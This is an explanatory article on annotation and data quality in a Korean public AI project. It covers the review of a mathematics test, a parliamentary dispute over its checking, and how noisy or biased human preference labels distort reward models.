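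Reviewers therefore had to catch the mistakes that the selection method let through. Two team members compared the models' solutions with the contributors' answers and asked the contributors about any solution that cast doubt on the official answer. They corrected 87 submissions and banned several people who had tried to submit AI-written questions. They also bought 112 problems from another project. At least one model had solved each of these, so reviewers could compare the model's reasoning with the author's.

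It would have been too difficult to have independent experts solve most of the hard questions, so an outside organisation examined a random sample of the collection and flagged about 5 percent of it. Son and colleagues fixed or clarified the flagged items and estimate that at most 5 percent of the collection has serious errors, since some flags were misunderstandings.

That limit is stated too confidently. The outside reviewers may have missed wrong answers to problems they couldn't solve themselves, and sampling adds uncertainty. The sample size isn't reported, but if they flagged five of 100 questions, the share they would have flagged in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. Fixing the flagged questions also left faulty ones outside the sample uncorrected.

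#### The complaint and NIA's reply

이 reports that at a parliamentary audit in October 2026, the legislator Kim Jang-gyeom criticised the test's four-month schedule and its use of only two internal reviewers, who compared answers without solving the problems themselves. He asked whether the government had eliminated companies on the basis of questions that nobody had properly checked.

Kim Hyung-chul, the head of NIA, replied that the agency had separately had every question checked by experts, including KAIST professors, and by another quality-control organisation. He added that the paper's authors and the project's contractors were not necessarily the same people.

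Both accounts could be true if NIA checked the questions after the team finished its own review. But the paper, published in May 2026, describes a check of only a sample, which is surprising because three members of its organising team list NIA as their employer. NIA could largely settle the matter by publishing how many questions its experts solved independently and how many answers they changed. Its head said the agency couldn't release everything before the third evaluation, but publishing those two numbers would not disclose anything about the questions.

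Errors in 5 percent of the answers probably wouldn't have changed the ranking unless the scores were close. If the faulty questions were a random 5 percent and no model matched the wrong answers, a model that should have scored 60 percent would score 57, and one that should have scored 56 would score 53.2. The gap would shrink from 4 points to 3.8. Ambiguous questions are a greater risk to the ranking, because one model's interpretation may happen to match the author's.

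The pay rates also discouraged contributors from writing original competition-style problems. Contributors told Son and colleagues that these took a long time to write but often failed to qualify for the highest rates, because models could solve them with more advanced mathematics. Building questions from specialist papers was a safer way to earn more. Contributors adapted to the pay rates, as annotators had adapted to the requirement to find six labels per video clip. A safety contract that paid more for each prompt that defeated a model could likewise attract obscure tricks instead of prompts that reflect the dangers ordinary users face.

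The team kept some questions that had contradictions or missing assumptions and tested whether models detected the flaws. A preference project could similarly keep disputed pairs of answers and check whether a reward model gives both answers similar scores.

### How wrong choices reach a reward model

A preference comparison can go wrong in the same way as a test answer, with the worse response marked as the better one. Suppose a share $p$ of careful people would choose answer A, and a share $e$ of all recorded choices is flipped at random. A appears as the winner when people chose A and the record is intact, or when they chose B and the record is flipped:

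$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If 90 percent of people prefer A to B and 20 percent of the choices are flipped, A wins 74 percent of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and B is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons A wins, so the flips shrink the gap from about 2.20 to 1.05.

| Share flipped | A's recorded share when 90% prefer A | Score gap | A's recorded share when 60% prefer A | Score gap |
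|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A choice made at random does only half as much damage as a flipped one, because it is right half the time.

As long as fewer than half the choices are flipped, A still comes out ahead given enough data, but the amount needed grows with the share flipped. When 60 percent of people prefer A, it takes about 92 comparisons with no flipped choices before the margin of error rules out an even split. With 20 percent flipped, it takes about 263.

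The smaller gap also weakens training. Developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds that the model gives A rather than B by nine, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about 2.8. A developer can compensate by lowering the penalty if every kind of comparison is equally noisy.

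#### Random errors can still distort priorities

Comparisons are unlikely to be equally noisy, because some judgements are harder than others. Suppose 90 percent of careful people prefer the medically accurate answer when two answers differ only in accuracy, and 80 percent prefer the better-written one when they differ only in style. The true gaps are then 2.20 and 1.39 in log-odds. If the two effects simply add up, an accurate but badly written answer should beat an inaccurate but well-written one by about 0.8.

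Suppose annotators without medical training flip 30 percent of the accuracy comparisons but only 5 percent of the style comparisons. The learned gaps become 0.66 for accuracy and 1.21 for style, so the elegant, inaccurate answer scores about half a point higher. Although every error was random, the reward model has learned to put style ahead of accuracy. A public programme that hires generalists for specialist questions therefore risks producing a model with the wrong priorities, not just a slightly weaker one.

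A developer who knows the flip rate for each kind of comparison can correct for it. In the first example, subtracting 0.2 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.6 gives the original 0.9. The developer could estimate the flip rate from gold items, but only if annotators make mistakes on them as often as on other items.

#### Why more data doesn't remove a shared bias

A shared preference for long answers is harder to deal with than random errors. Suppose 60 percent of people would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both carefully, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points on a log-odds scale. If hurried annotators treat length as a sign of effort, and this adds one point to the longer answer, the shorter one trails by 0.59 points and wins only 36 percent of comparisons.

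The margin of error on that 36 percent is about nine points with 100 comparisons and about one point with 10,000. The larger sample lets the developer be far more certain of the result, even though it is still wrong.

One remedy is to include length as a separate factor when fitting the reward model, then leave it out of the final score. This would also remove credit for useful length, such as when a recipe includes all the steps. A better but more expensive method is to have some annotators check each claim before choosing, and compare their choices with those of annotators working at normal speed. The difference would show how much of the preference for length remains when annotators read carefully.

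### What agreement figures reveal about noise

Agreement between annotators doesn't directly measure the flip rate. Two people would agree on 68 percent of pairs if each made random mistakes 20 percent of the time, but also if neither made mistakes and opinion was divided 80 to 20.

The disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 allow a rough estimate of the flip rate, which is how often annotators choose the worse answer. MultiPref's four annotators were divided on 39 percent of pairs. If every pair had a clearly better answer and errors fell evenly across people and pairs, a flip rate of about 12 percent would produce that much disagreement. For HelpSteer2, where 24 percent of pairs were disputed, the rate would be at most about 9 percent.

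The true rates of independent error are probably lower, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to taste. The rates could be higher if the mistakes are concentrated in a few difficult pairs. This calculation can't detect errors that annotators share, because shared errors produce agreement. It also doesn't apply to Upstage's data, which may come from very different annotators.

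Even experts often disagree on questions with factual answers. For their 2026 review, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had professors, postdoctoral researchers and students read research papers and record details such as how each paper's annotators were recruited and paid. After pilots and long discussions, two readers still agreed on only 79 percent of the details. They agreed well on pay, which papers state plainly if they mention it, and less well on expertise, which readers often had to infer. A ministry shouldn't expect a higher figure from new annotators comparing two chatbot answers.

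### When models provide the feedback

Developers increasingly replace human comparisons with ones generated by models. Chalkidis describes a method in which a developer writes down the objectives, such as refusing to help with crimes, and asks a model to follow them. The model's careful answer becomes the chosen response and an ordinary answer becomes the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. For models that reason before answering, developers can produce examples of the reasoning in a similar way, without people writing them.

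The developers' documents don't give enough information for a good estimate of the share of feedback that now comes from models. Chalkidis found that developers often don't disclose how they collected human feedback for recent releases, and warned that this can hide the people who did the work. The shift towards model feedback is clear, but a developer that doesn't mention annotators may still have used them.

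Cost is one reason to use models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting details of 72 annotation tasks by hand cost €6,300 in staff time, or about €88 per task. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the same kind of details for 2,667 tasks cost €8,300, or about €3 per task. The model matched individual human readers on 75 percent of the details, slightly less often than the readers matched one another.

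That task was finding facts in documents, and the researchers could tell how well the model did only because people had already produced a checked set of answers. A model that judges chatbot answers may rarely flip its verdict at random, but if it is biased toward long answers, that bias will be present in every one of a million comparisons. Developers still need human choices to find such a bias. With about 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, each judged by one person, they could estimate how often the model agrees with people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

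#### What people are still paid to do

The Korean project spends public money on several kinds of human judgement that models can't easily replace, such as writing new problems and correcting machine translations. Both the mathematics team and the ministry's calls for shared data exclude AI-written questions, though inspectors may struggle to enforce the ban as models improve. Contributors wrote about 92 percent of the mathematics problems in English, and professional translators edited the machine-translated Korean versions. This works for mathematics, but translated preference pairs could carry American assumptions about politeness or family into a Korean model.

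People also helped decide which teams stayed in the competition. Edaily reports that the second round gave 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert evaluation and 25 for evaluation by users. Most of the points therefore came from human feedback, which the government used to choose between developers rather than to train a model. Motif Technologies came first on the international benchmark but still lost its place.

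Each judgement matters much more in this use, because one careless expert on a small panel could make a company lose its place, whereas one careless choice among 500,000 training items makes almost no difference. A critic quoted by Edaily complained that it was hard to tell what expertise the expert evaluation was based on. The ministry could address this by publishing the experts' fields, their individual scores without names, and how often they agreed.

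Reviewers' independence is also a concern. At the October audit, Kim Jang-gyeom said that another agency, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, had at least 215 cases in the previous year where people who helped select a project also judged its results. Someone who recommended a contractor may be reluctant to fail its work. The figure doesn't cover the model project's data, but the same conflict could weaken any acceptance check.

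### Private and academic records are often no better

It would be unfair to judge these gaps against an ideal that private developers and academics rarely meet. The documents that Chalkidis surveyed, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, mostly made clear what form the preference task took, for example whether annotators compared answers or edited them. But they had gaps on how annotators were selected and trained, and gave few details of how developers chose the prompts or filtered the data. They also rarely explained which objective should take priority when objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

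Academic papers are better on some points. In the review by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90 percent of tasks and described the annotators' expertise for 87 percent. But only 34 percent of tasks came with published guidelines, and details of pay were often missing. Without the guidelines, a reader can't tell whether annotators preferred long answers because they liked them or because the instructions asked for detail.

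Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less information than papers that built datasets, even though the evaluations often supported their main claims. Reporting improved from 2018 to 2021, but more slowly after 2022, when a leading group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors. The checklist may have had little effect, or may have formalised habits already spreading. The review probably makes the field look better than it is, because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned annotation prominently.

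Kunilovskaya and colleagues also caution that a missing detail doesn't prove that the work was careless. A paper or a ministry's press release may omit training that took place. The Korean mathematics test is better documented than many private datasets. Its makers published the pay range, the number of reviewers, the share of questions that outsiders flagged and their reasons for not checking everything.

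The legislator based most of his questions on those disclosures. A company with a worse test and no paper would not have faced them, so contractors may conclude that it is safer to publish less. The ministry could reduce that incentive by requiring every contractor to report the same basic facts: how many people judged each item, how they were trained and paid, how often they agreed, and what share of a random sample was wrong. It already asks bidders how they plan to pay their workers, so asking afterwards what they paid would be a small addition.
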